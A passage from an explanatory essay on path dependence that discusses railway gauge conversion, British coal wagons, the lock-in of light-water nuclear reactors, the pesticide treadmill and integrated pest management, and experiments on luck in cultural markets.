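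To measure the effects, he compared rail and steamship freight on 52 routes into the South, since steamships had never faced breaks of gauge. After the change, rail traffic rose sharply relative to steamship traffic, especially on shorter routes, where the fixed cost of a break had added most to the cost per mile. The effect disappeared beyond about 700 to 750 miles. But total shipments grew no faster on the shorter routes than on the longer ones through 1890, and the cartel's prices did not fall. Railway share prices rose as if investors expected a windfall, particularly for lines that had had breaks.

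Gross has good evidence that the railways did not pass their savings on to customers in those years. His claim that the cartel made the conversion possible is harder to test, because he cannot observe the same railways without a cartel. Other regions had converted without this association, though usually line by line or through common ownership. The Southern companies converted shortly before federal law restricted cartels. The Interstate Commerce Act banned railways from sharing out traffic in February 1887, and the Sherman Act outlawed agreements in restraint of trade in 1890.

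### Who gains from going first

Puffert's simulation helps to explain why the Southern companies needed to move together. In the run that ended with 176 broad-gauge lines and 80 narrow-gauge lines, converting costs a line 10 units, and each other line it can reach without a break of gauge is worth 0.08 units. If a narrow-gauge line on the border, with equal numbers of neighbours of each gauge, converted alone, it would gain access to 176 lines but lose access to 79. The net gain of about 7.8 units is less than the cost, so the line doesn't convert. If all 80 convert at once, each gains access to 176 lines and loses none, for a gain of about 14.1 units, which exceeds the cost.

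By the same arithmetic, the border line's conversion benefits other lines about as much as itself, so they could pay it to switch, as the two American railways did in Ontario. A single owner of both networks would also have more reason to convert, because it would receive all the gains. In 1869 the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio that had a gauge of 4 ft 10 in. It widened its own track by half an inch and narrowed theirs by the same amount, which left a difference of only half an inch and let its trains run on both.

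Liebowitz and Margolis argued that people who stand to gain will find ways to remove an inefficient outcome, and Puffert thinks the American record supports them on this. The record also supports Arthur, because the companies were resolving a diversity of gauges that early accidents had created, and they settled on a gauge that those accidents had made common. A better-informed industry could have avoided the cost of both the breaks of gauge and the conversions. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is second-degree path dependence, because the early builders did not know how valuable long-distance traffic would become.

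Elsewhere the gains from a common gauge were often smaller, or nobody could realize them. In Australia, New South Wales first persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt 5 ft 3 in, then changed its chief engineer and switched to 4 ft 8½ in. Victoria had already ordered equipment and appealed to the British colonial administration, which refused to intervene. The estimated cost of fixing the mismatch rose from £15,000–20,000 in 1853 to £2.4 million in 1897 and £12.1 million in 1913. For decades the separate governments could not agree on how to split it. The national government finally sponsored a 4 ft 8½ in network between the state capitals from 1957 to 1982.

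Puffert suspects that states are worse at changing gauge than private companies, because they respond less to market incentives and a larger system can rarely buy them out. But the Netherlands and the German state of Baden both abandoned their broad gauges in the 1850s, while their networks were small and their neighbours' traffic was valuable. Conversion was difficult in Australia because several governments had to share the cost, which grew with delay. Spain could decide alone, but by the time it joined the European Union, conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion. It has since used routine maintenance to fit sleepers that take either gauge, so that a later change will be cheaper.

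### The collieries' wagons

Britain ended its gauge dispute in 1892 but kept the small coal wagons of its early railways for another half century. Many of these wagons belonged to collieries rather than railway companies. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages", an example of how an industrial pioneer gets stuck with its own achievements. Larger wagons would have needed different terminals, sidings and loading equipment, because Britain had built the existing ones for small wagons.

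Puffert describes the later argument over whether Veblen was right. In the late 1990s the economic historian Va Nee Van Vleck argued that the small wagons were efficient because they brought coal to users in small lots when needed, which she called a crude just-in-time system, and reduced road haulage. Larger wagons would have left more coal at the station for carts and lorries to deliver.

Scott replied in 1999 and 2001 that few coal users had benefited from small deliveries. The wagons were also in poor condition, with antiquated brakes and lubrication, and belonged to many different owners. He estimated that replacing them with large modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent (presumably for moving coal, not for the whole railway) and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year.

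Van Vleck found smaller savings than Scott mostly because she assumed that the regulations and the ownership of the wagons would stay the same. Scott let both change, and much of his saving comes from that. Her figures are therefore a better guide to what a railway manager could have gained by buying larger wagons under the existing rules, and his to what the rules cost the country.

Those rules made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, when it suited both railways and collieries for collieries to supply their own wagons, and the regulations protected wagon owners from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century, the rules obliged the railways to haul even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Modernising would also have saved a railway little until it had replaced a large proportion of the old wagons, presumably because a train of old and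 new wagons is limited by its worst brakes. Scott concluded that these obstacles made the railways' own return too low to justify the investment, although the return to the country was high.

The Southern railways in 1886 controlled both the track and the rolling stock, and their cartel kept the gains. In Britain, larger wagons would have saved the railways money, but the collieries held rights that the railways would have had to buy out. Britain replaced the small wagons only after the state nationalised coal and the railways following the Second World War, and then did so quickly.

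Puffert thinks this may be the third-degree path dependence that Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had demonstrated, but he is not certain. The case qualifies only if changing the institutions would have cost less than the wagons were wasting, and Scott did not estimate that cost. The cost of nationalisation is not a usable estimate, because the government took over coal and the railways for much larger reasons than wagons. A narrower reform, such as buying out the wagon owners' rights, might have been far cheaper, but Parliament would still have had to confront the owners, who had strong reasons to defend an arrangement that made other people pay for their old wagons.

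## Light-water nuclear reactors

A state ended Britain's lock-in to small coal wagons, but in nuclear power a state seems to have started the lock-in. Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that the light-water reactor took the world market largely because the US Navy chose it early for submarines. Government programmes and below-cost contracts then brought it into civilian power stations before its rivals were ready, although some of those rivals may have been better.

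A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release neutrons that split more atoms, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. In most designs, a substance called a moderator slows the neutrons to the speed that best sustains the reaction, and a coolant carries the heat away.

| Family | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel | Main early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
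| Heavy water | Water rich in deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium at first, enriched in later British plants | Britain, France |

Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains a higher proportion of atoms that split easily. The two types are pressurised-water reactors, which pass their heat to a separate circuit that makes the steam, and boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the core.

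### From the submarine to the power station

Di Nucci (2019), in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, reports that engineers were studying about 100 kinds of reactor in 1955, and that only 12 were still serious candidates by the next big international conference, in 1958.

Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1946, wanted a submarine that could stay under water because its engines needed no air. The reactor had to be powerful but fit inside a hull, so Westinghouse and the Argonne National Laboratory cooled the core with water under high pressure. According to Cowan, Rickover chose this design before all the studies of the options were complete. The *Nautilus* received its pressurised-water reactor in 1954. General Electric built a rival, cooled by liquid sodium, for the *Seawolf*, but its steam equipment had problems and the Navy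 made the *Nautilus* type its standard. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction.

Rickover also wanted a reactor for aircraft carriers. When the government dropped that project to pay for a civilian power station, he proposed a power reactor that would also teach the Navy something useful for a future carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that controlled American nuclear research, wanted to do more research first, but it did not get its way. Rickover's proposal led to Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first large American nuclear power station.

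John Lindberg notes in Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* that gas-graphite reactors still looked more likely to win at this point. Britain's Calder Hall station began producing electricity in 1956, before Shippingport. A series of turnkey contracts then changed the market. Under these contracts, Westinghouse and General Electric fixed the price of a plant in advance and paid for any overrun themselves. For its Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the cost the AEC had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965.

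Public money helped light-water reactors. In 1962 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy set aside $20 million for large light-water plants. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war, with around 40 per cent of its research going to power reactors. Congress also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The study values this subsidy at no less than the whole civilian reactor research budget from 1954 to 1972, though with great uncertainty. The limit covered any design, so in practice it favoured whichever one was ready to build.

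The United States also subsidised exports. Under a joint programme with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six European countries, buyers got cheap loans and deferred payment for fuel, but only for types of reactor that American laboratories had already developed to an advanced stage. The programme sold just three plants. Di Nucci still thinks it mattered a great deal, because it obliged American manufacturers to license their designs to European firms or set up subsidiaries in Europe. According to Cowan, American utilities then took the Europeans' abandonment of their own gas-graphite reactors as a sign that light water was good, while Europeans drew the same conclusion from the rush of American orders.

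### Two ways of learning

Cowan describes two feedbacks. The first, which is the only one of the two in Arthur's model of competing technologies, is that building a plant makes the next plant of the same design cheaper and more reliable. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that the first completed plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent and the second by a further 4 per cent. A new design competing with one that already had two finished plants would therefore start with a cost disadvantage of about 16 per cent.

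That handicap is real but not overwhelming. If the gains shrink as quickly as Zimmerman's figures suggest, a government could have paid for a second design to catch up after a few plants. But the lead Cowan describes was much larger than two plants. By the early 1960s, light water had years of naval operation, a trained workforce and two large firms committed to selling it.

The second feedback concerns knowledge. Nobody knows how good a new reactor will be until somebody has built and run it, and each trial reduces uncertainty only about the design tested. Cowan compared the problem to a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The only way to learn about an arm is to pull it, and a player who stops trying the others too early may settle on the wrong one.

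Suppose a familiar reactor is worth 10 units to whoever builds it. An untried one is equally likely to be worth 13 or 5, so its average value is 9. A utility that needs one plant will choose the familiar design, and so will the next utility, because nobody has learned anything new about the untried one. Suppose instead that a planner is responsible for 20 plants. Building the untried reactor once loses 1 unit on average compared with the familiar one. But half the time it turns out to be worth 13, and the other 19 plants then gain 3 units each. On average, the trial therefore gains the planner 27.5 units, whereas a utility building one plant would lose 1. The first feedback makes matters worse, because experience keeps improving the familiar design while nobody runs the trial.

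Here the market can settle on the worse reactor even though each utility is sensible and well informed. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that this kind of outcome is remediable in principle. Their usual argument, that the owner of a better technology will outbid its rival, is weaker than it was for video recorders. Several reactor designs had rich sponsors, but the American sponsor funded light water for use in submarines, so the amount it spent had little to do with what the design was worth to a power company.

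The early orders also suggest that belief explains some of what Cowan attributed to knowledge. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, whose history of the industry he cites, emphasised how far orders ran ahead of experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while utilities that year ordered reactors averaging 926. The buyers knew rather little about plants of that size, whatever they had learned from the small ones. They trusted the manufacturers' claims that each larger generation would be far cheaper, and those claims turned out to be wrong.

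### How good the alternatives were

Cowan calls a technology superior if it would have yielded the greatest net benefit had it survived instead of its rivals. This is the right definition, but nobody can observe how much benefit the losing reactor designs, or the electric cars that engineers neglected, would have yielded.

Engineering estimates from the 1950s show that light water had no clear advantage over other reactor types, but they are too rough to show that it was worse. A 1954 summary by Theodore Stern gave the expected cost of electricity from four types of reactor. Boiling water was the cheapest at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, followed by a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, at 6.5. Pressurised water, the Navy's choice, was third at 6.8, and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor was last at 10.3. Stern thought that even the gap between the first and the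 last might fall within the margin of error. A later comparison by J. A. Lane covered seven types, including gas-graphite and heavy water, but it assumed fairly small plants, which Cowan thought probably put water reactors at a disadvantage. Nobody had yet run any of these reactors commercially when the estimates were made.

Operating records are better evidence. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had a higher average load factor than light-water reactors, meaning they produced a larger share of their maximum possible output. Cowan acknowledged that his figures did not allow for differences in regulation. When he averaged within each country first, light water did much better because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still trailed heavy water. Part of the difference comes from the design, because most heavy-water reactors can refuel without shutting down. But most of the experience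 was Canadian, and some of the cost figures came from Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran the reactors, so it is difficult to tell how much of the performance was due to the reactor and how much to the operator.

Light-water reactors have since improved. The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, gives a world average capacity factor of 83.7 per cent for 2025. It finds that the largest gains came in the 1980s and 1990s, and much of that improvement came after Cowan's data end. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, so the average mostly reflects their performance. A defender of light water could argue that its early record was misleading, and Cowan could reply that any design would have improved with that much practice. The figures are consistent with both views.

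Britain's record is just as ambiguous. In 1965 its government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), a gas-graphite design, for a second round of power stations. Di Nucci calls the result a technological and commercial disaster, and *Why British nuclear flopped* describes the usual account, in which that choice ruined nuclear power in the country. Yet Cowan found that from the mid-1980s the AGR had looked more reliable and more available than other types. *Why British nuclear flopped* also reports that the pressurised-water plant Britain is now building at Hinkley Point will produce electricity at six times the cost of a modern South Korean station or an early British one. South Korea, too, builds mostly pressurised-water reactors. If costs can vary that much within one family of designs, a comparison between families is reliable only when the difference is very large or both have the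 same builder and regulator.

India stayed with heavy-water reactors, and its Rajasthan 7 unit took 163 months to build, while China finished the pressurised-water Zhangzhou 2 in 62 months. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's speed to building standard designs in series. That advantage comes from experience, so the comparison provides little evidence about heavy water itself.

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing an inherently safer reactor, even after severe accidents. This is plausible, but other designs also carried risks. For example, the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl used graphite as its moderator.

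### Politics and the size of the sponsor

Di Nucci attributes light water's success to the priority the United States gave to military work, the close ties between its government and industry, and its control of uranium enrichment. The government sold enriched fuel cheaply, which gave American manufacturers an advantage that no other country could match. Britain and France at first had little choice but to use graphite and natural uranium, because the United States had cut them off from its nuclear technology in 1946 and they wanted plutonium for bombs. The needs of electricity consumers had as little influence on their design as on the American one.

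The economist Duncan Burn credited markets instead. He argued that American authorities let several designs develop side by side, while Britain chose one and continued with it past the point where it could easily stop. Di Nucci accepts the contrast but objects that Burn hardly considered how much the American manufacturers owed to public research and subsidies. Burn's point does limit Cowan's thesis a little, because the alternatives had some trials in demonstration plants that the AEC paid for, including gas-cooled reactors and breeders. But they lacked the long run of commercial orders that would have shown how they performed at full size.

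Politics also explains some of the timing. France had developed gas-graphite reactors partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and it switched to light-water reactors in 1969, after President de Gaulle left office. The French manufacturer Framatome had held a licence from Westinghouse since 1958.

This is consistent with Cowan, whose account is also about a navy and a government, but it changes what should count as contingent. If American money and industry would have spread almost any American design around the world, then an American design was likely to win and only the type of reactor was undecided. Rickover's choice for submarines was not much of an accident either, since the Navy tried a rival at sea and it did worse. The more doubtful step came afterwards, when a reactor designed to fit a hull became the starting point for power stations, where space hardly matters. If the carrier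 project had continued, or the AEC had been allowed to do further research, Shippingport might have been a different kind of plant.

Rickover, a few officials and legislators, and two companies made the decisive choices about reactors. Everybody could see that these choices were important, unlike the incident with the dog in Arthur's island example. But the people making them were judging submarines, weapons programmes or market share, and nobody had the job of asking which reactor would be the cheapest and safest source of electricity in fifty years.

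### Reactors since 2025

Light-water reactors dominate new construction as much as ever. *Under Construction Reactors*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave these counts by type on 9 December 2025.

| Type | Reactors under construction | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised light water | 55 | 59,727 |
| Boiling light water | 2 | 2,653 |
| Fast breeder | 4 | 2,054 |
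| Pressurised heavy water | 1 | 630 |

Light water had 57 of the 62 reactors under construction and 96 per cent of the capacity. By July 2026 the total had risen to 77, including 37 in China, according to the IAEA's *Under Construction*. Grout, in *Global Nuclear Power Fleet*, classes 68 of the 77 as modern light-water designs and counts only eight gas-graphite reactors still in service, all British AGRs, down from 43 in 1989.

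The countries that once backed other designs have mostly switched to light-water reactors. Canada's one reactor under construction, at Darlington in Ontario, is a small boiling-water unit, and Britain's two are the pressurised-water reactors at Hinkley Point. India is the main exception. In March 2026 its regulator approved excavation for two more heavy-water reactors, and in April its prototype fast breeder started its first chain reaction, according to JAIF (2026), the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Over the same few weeks Poland's state nuclear company applied to build three Westinghouse pressurised-water reactors, and China began work on another of its own.

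Some newer designs are also progressing. China has run a pair of small gas-cooled reactors since 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA flags leading SMR projects*. JAIF's list for March 2026 includes early talks between the developer newcleo and the US regulator over a lead-cooled fast reactor, and a University of Illinois application to build a small gas-cooled reactor for research. These are demonstrations and first steps in licensing. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, which is hostile to nuclear power, reports from independent industry data that no small modular or advanced reactor started up or began construction in 2025.

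Light-water reactors remained dominant after the American firms that promoted them lost their hold on the market. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* finds that 94 per cent of the reactors started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. Russia developed pressurised-water reactors for its submarines independently of the American programme, which is some evidence that navies would have favoured the type anyway.

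Lindberg, in Nuclear Engineering International, attributes part of this persistence to regulators, who wrote their rules as light-water reactors spread, so other designs have to meet requirements that were not written for them. He notes that accidents have not led governments or utilities to push for other reactors, and expects that a collapse of confidence in light water would be more likely to end nuclear power than to bring in a replacement. Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania and Germany had already closed all their reactors when Taiwan closed its last one in May 2025. They could do so because electricity has other sources, so lock-in to one reactor design did not mean lock-in to nuclear power.

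## Chemical pesticides and the loss of natural pest control

Farmers who control insects with chemicals often cannot go back to natural pest control because the spraying has destroyed it, whereas countries that close their nuclear reactors can go back to other sources of power. Of the cases economists have studied as lock-in, pest control therefore comes closest to reliance on a technology itself.

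*Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses evidence from Texas and Israel to try to explain why chemical control remained dominant although many people claimed that its main competitor, integrated pest management (IPM), was better. IPM relies on predatory insects, crop rotation and regular field inspections, and uses chemicals sparingly. Farmers who spray by the calendar try to kill every pest, while those who use IPM tolerate some damage, as long as the lost crop is worth less than the cost of saving it.

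### How spraying removes the alternative

Broad-spectrum insecticides such as DDT kill both pests and the insects that eat them. The surviving pests tend to be resistant, and they multiply with fewer predators around. Insects that predators had kept scarce can become serious pests too. Farmers then spray more often or switch to another chemical, and either choice kills more predators. Writers on agriculture call this cycle the pesticide treadmill.

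Pesticide use also affects farmers who never spray. Cowan and Gunby note that pesticide drifting from conventional farms can upset the balance of predators and prey on nearby farms. Predators also fly into sprayed fields and die there. According to Puffert, integrated pest management (IPM) is practical only if all neighboring farms use it.

Suppose ten farms lie close together, and spraying earns each of them 10 units a season whatever the neighbours do. Natural pest control earns 4 units, plus 1 for every neighbour who doesn't spray, so it earns 13 if all ten farmers stop spraying. A farmer who stops alone drops from 10 units to 4, and stopping breaks even only if six neighbours have stopped too. All ten would gain by stopping together, and ten farmers can probably meet and agree. Where hundreds of farms affect one another, persuading everyone often takes too much effort.

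So far the case resembles that of the Southern railways, but converted track could carry traffic at once, whereas it takes time for predators to return and for farmers to learn. If the ten farms earn only 4 units each for the first two seasons, each loses 12 units and needs four more seasons to make up the loss. For a farmer who borrows at 25 per cent a year, the change never pays, even if the gain is permanent. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, list high interest rates among the reasons why farmers in developing countries hesitate to adopt IPM.

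Research and advice follow the dominant method. Cowan and Gunby cite an estimate that research on chemical control cost about five times as much as research on biological control. The maker of an insecticide can spread its costs over sales wherever the pest occurs, but an IPM programme has to suit a particular crop, region and climate, and individual farmers have to do much of the learning themselves. Farmers who used IPM also reported that lenders were reluctant to give them credit for anything except pesticides.

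Wolff and Recke describe the result among tomato growers in Ghana. Farmers used to control pests by pulling weeds, removing egg masses and, above all, leaving land fallow for some years. As the population grew, they shortened the fallow periods and welcomed subsidised pesticides, partly because they could see the insects dying. They became skilled at choosing and applying chemicals and forgot much of what they knew about other methods. When the drawbacks became clear, they could no longer return to their old methods. By the late 1990s growers were spending up to $500 a hectare on pesticides, their largest cost, while yields per hectare fell.

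The farmers had lost knowledge, and the market also discouraged crop rotation, which would have helped them. A four-year rotation needs buyers for three other crops, but Ghanaian traders specialise in single crops and deal with the districts known for them. An international assessment of agriculture published by Weltagrarbericht links reliance on pesticides more generally to a loss of farmers' knowledge of crops and insects. Some writers similarly expect people who delegate work to AI to lose the skill of doing it.

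### An alternative that gets worse

In Arthur's model, a technology that loses the market still works as well as it did before. Betamax recorders worked no worse after VHS won, and anyone can still make a Dvorak keyboard. With pesticides, each additional farmer who sprays makes natural pest control less effective, and pests' resistance makes spraying less effective too. A farmer's income can therefore fall every year while spraying remains the best choice, provided that natural pest control has deteriorated even more than spraying has.

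A small change to Puffert's first numerical example, in which each technology wins half the time, shows how much this matters. Call the two technologies spraying and natural control, and suppose that each farmer who sprays adds 0.1 to the value of spraying and takes 0.1 off the value of natural control for everyone else. Once 21 farmers have adopted each method, a farmer who would naturally prefer predators gets 10 units from them and 10.1 from spraying, so everybody sprays from then on. Natural control wins fewer than one run in ten thousand. Even if each sprayer takes off only 0.01, natural control wins about one run in seven.

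The example leaves out pests' resistance to pesticides, which would help natural control, and it treats all the farmers as one neighbourhood. Still, it suggests that small events matter much less when one technology damages its rival and the rival does no damage in return. The outcome is then hard to reverse even though it depended little on chance. The path dependence that Cowan and Gunby describe is mostly local. A cluster of farms may settle on either method depending on who started where, and a new pest or a resistant strain sometimes disrupts that pattern.

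Farmers kept relying on spraying through every change of product, but they were not locked in to any particular chemical or supplier. When DDT and related compounds stopped working, they moved to carbamates and pyrethroids, which are different classes of insecticide.

### Cotton in Sudan and Nicaragua

Bakker, Van der Werf and colleagues (2020), in *Neonicotinoids in global agriculture*, compared five histories of the pesticide treadmill: cotton in Sudan, Nicaragua and Texas, bananas in Costa Rica, and rice in Indonesia. Because they chose cases with both a documented lock-in and a documented escape, the comparison shows how far spraying can go but not how often growers escape.

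| | Sudan | Nicaragua |
|---|---|---|
| Sprays a year, early | 1 (1960–61) | 5 (mid-1950s) |
| Sprays a year, at the peak | 8 (1980–81) | 28 (late 1960s) |
| Effect on cotton | Unprofitable by the mid-1970s | Yields down 15–30% |
| After IPM | 3 sprays, with no loss of yield | Pesticide use down 30% and yields up, then a relapse |

In Sudan, tenants on a large state irrigation scheme grew cotton, but a central administration decided how to control pests. Although it could have coordinated neighbouring farms, the scheme still came to rely on more and more pesticide. DDT stopped working against a leaf-sucking insect called the jassid, and the whitefly, until then a minor pest, became a major one as its predators died. In the 1970s growers signed "package deals" under which chemical companies took over all pest control and guaranteed a minimum yield. This guarantee gave the companies little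 reason to limit spraying, and the area under these deals grew from 30,000 hectares in 1973 to 80,000 in 1978.

In Nicaragua, banks helped drive the spraying by tying loans to yields and specifying in their contracts which chemicals to use and how often. The government banned the insecticide methyl parathion in 1953 after it poisoned and killed people, but the growers' associations got the ban lifted within the year. Cotton covered only a small area then. By the mid-1960s it took up 40 per cent of the country's cultivated land, and a ban would have cost far more.

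### How growers reduced their spraying

In all five histories, a crisis came before the growers changed course. In Sudan, a ministerial decree banned DDT and the package deals. Growers first switched to other insecticides. Spraying fell only after scientists had developed biological control and shown on large plots that fewer sprays were enough. An insurance scheme also compensated early adopters of IPM for crops they lost to pests, covering the bad first seasons that deter farmers from changing.

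Nicaragua had a programme to deal with its pest crisis but could not make the change last. It opened a cotton research station in 1967, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization helped it train technicians and set up demonstration fields. Then drought brought new outbreaks. There were too few trained technicians, and banks paid farmers bonuses for above-normal yields. Growers went back to heavy chemical use, this time raising the doses rather than spraying more often. The Sandinista government tried again in 1982, banning the older insecticides and requiring measures against the boll weevil between seasons. By 1984 the programme was one of the largest in Central America, but war and economic collapse then undermined it. Pesticide use eventually fell, but so did cotton growing, from a peak of 175,000 hectares to 35,000 in 1990.

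Some Texan growers also escaped the crisis by giving up cotton. Bakker and colleagues credit IPM, public advisers and legislation with ending the crisis across most of the state, and on the High Plains they also credit a coordinating agency. For the Trans-Pecos region, the only explanation they list is a reduction in the area planted with cotton.

In Arizona, whiteflies excrete a sugary liquid that makes cotton sticky, and buyers pay much less for sticky cotton or refuse it. *Chronicling 25 Years of IPM in Arizona* (Ellsworth, Fournier and colleagues, 2016) shows that growers' costs of controlling the insect rose sharply in the early and mid-1990s. Selective insecticides introduced in 1996 "changed everything", according to *50 years of the ICC & Moving AZ Forward* (Ellsworth, 2009). By 2000, cotton, vegetable and melon growers had also agreed among themselves on how to manage the pest. Arizona's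 way out thus depended on both better chemicals and cooperation.

Farmers can organise against a pest. Cooperative campaigns eradicated the boll weevil in the American South and the pink bollworm in California. They saved farmers money in the long run, though Choices' *Are Community Based Approaches to Manage Herbicide Resistance Wisdom or Folly* adds that they took considerable time and investment. Even though a disease threatens their industry, fewer of Florida's citrus growers have joined coordinated spraying than its effectiveness would justify. Choices' *Uncertainty Undermines Area Wide Pest Management for Citrus Greening in Florida* suggests that uncertainty adds to the cost of taking part. Organising farmers also does not in itself move them away from chemicals, since the Florida scheme coordinates spraying.

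### What growers could have known, and who lost

The first users of DDT could hardly have foreseen the treadmill, but later ones could. Bakker and colleagues cite a 1951 description of it by the entomologist Paul DeBach, and Rachel Carson argued for biological control in *Silent Spring* in 1962. Sudan's spraying increased eightfold over the next two decades. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the early adoption looks like second-degree path dependence, but the later increases are harder to excuse that way.

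Better knowledge would not have helped a farmer acting alone much, because the neighbours' spray would still have drifted over. Liebowitz and Margolis's usual remedy, an owner who subsidises the better technology, does not work well here either, because nobody can own predators that fly from field to field. Wolff and Recke note that chemical companies sell private goods and promote them heavily, while much of what IPM offers is closer to a public good. Only chemical pesticides have a rich sponsor, so sponsorship may well favour the worse technology.

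Whether chemical control was worse depends on whose losses are counted. Harper and Zilberman separate side effects that reduce farm production, such as resistance and new pests, from those that fall mainly on others, such as poisoned wildlife, contaminated water, food residues and harm to workers' health. Wolff and Recke assume that chemical control is inferior. A study of resistance published by the National Academies takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that productive farming and dense populations depend on keeping nature out of balance, and that effective insect control without chemicals is hard to imagine.

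The Sudanese and Nicaraguan figures are good evidence that heavy spraying was inferior even for the growers, though they don't settle whether farming could do without insecticides. Sudan cut five of its eight sprays and lost no yield. For the case to count as remediable, the research, training and insurance would also have had to cost less than the spraying they replaced. That seems likely on such a large scheme, but the spraying figures alone can't establish it.

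IPM also spread less than its reported profits would suggest. White and Wetzstein (1995), in *Market Effects of Cotton Integrated Pest Management*, note that published research generally found that cotton IPM reduced chemical use and raised net returns, yet many farmers had adopted only parts of it or none. IPM may have had drawbacks for farmers that the research left out, such as the time spent inspecting fields or the risk of a bad year. Peshin and Pimentel, who edited a survey of IPM, report that its more complex practices had still not spread widely after four decades of programmes.

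### Pesticides since the 1990s

Neonicotinoids, introduced in the 1990s, are the newest large group of insecticides. Companies often coat seeds with them, so the growing plant carries the poison whether or not pests appear. Bakker and colleagues report that they had become the world's most widely used insecticides, with 24 per cent of the market and use in more than 120 countries. In 2011 American farmers planted coated seed on 42 million hectares, or 57 per cent of the land under maize, soybeans and cotton.

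By 2020 researchers had recorded more than 1,000 cases of resistance to neonicotinoids, 250 of them in the whitefly species that plagued Sudan's cotton. This count also rises with more testing, so it doesn't measure how much of the crop is at risk. But some farmers have raised their doses or gone back to older, more harmful chemicals, as expected on the pesticide treadmill. Indonesia had escaped the treadmill in rice by ending pesticide subsidies and training millions of farmers. Bakker and colleagues fear that Asian rice growers have abandoned those lessons, since neonicotinoids have brought renewed pest problems and heavier spraying.

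Coated seed also makes the skills of integrated pest management (IPM) redundant, because a farmer whose crop is already treated has no reason to inspect it and decide whether to spray. Farmers who prefer untreated seed can find it hard to buy.

Governments have begun to restrict some pesticides before any collapse in yields, mainly because of harm to bees and other wildlife. In 2018 the European Union banned the outdoor use of seed treated with three neonicotinoids. Several member states had used emergency authorisations to let their farmers keep using neonicotinoids after an earlier EU restriction, and some farmers and lobby groups maintain that modern agriculture cannot do without these chemicals.

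## Experiments that run the same market many times

Each case so far happened only once, so nobody can check whether another technology could have won. Page thinks the petrol engine would win every rerun of the 1890s, and Kay thinks the same of QWERTY, while Arthur and David believe other winners were possible.

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use Harry Potter to show how hard it is to separate luck from quality. Eight publishers rejected the first book before it sold millions of copies. If someone attributes its success partly to luck, a fan can always reply that the book was what people wanted. Sales figures can't settle the argument, because they don't measure quality separately from success. Settling it would require rerunning history several times from the day of publication. If the book became famous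 in only some runs, that would show chance played a part.

Galbraith and Kay add that many markets that look stuck are only slow to innovate, and that researchers often struggle to tell the difference. Puffert ran his railway simulation 1,600 times, but the simulated lines followed rules he had written. Experimenters can instead put real people into several copies of the same market.

### Eight markets for the same songs

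For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them free. A fifth of the visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and developed separately.

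The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first version showed the songs in a grid, in a different order for each visitor. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

The experiment measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where people chose without knowing what others had chosen. This share reflects that audience's taste and does not measure musical merit, but it is what a forecaster would want to know.

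In all eight worlds, the hits took a larger share of downloads than they did in the independent group, and the gap between hits and flops widened in the second version of the experiment, which listed songs by popularity. The hits also differed from world to world. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads across all 28 pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance even if listeners didn't influence one another, especially because the average song in the first version had only about 17 downloads in each world. So they split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves in the same way. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and by more still in the second version.

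The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable share of downloads, while songs of middling quality had the least predictable rank. According to Bohemian's *Baa Ha Ha*, Watts roughly estimated that a song's appeal accounted for about half of its movement and luck for the rest. Salganik and Watts got similar results when they repeated the experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants, whose tastes differed from those of the original group.

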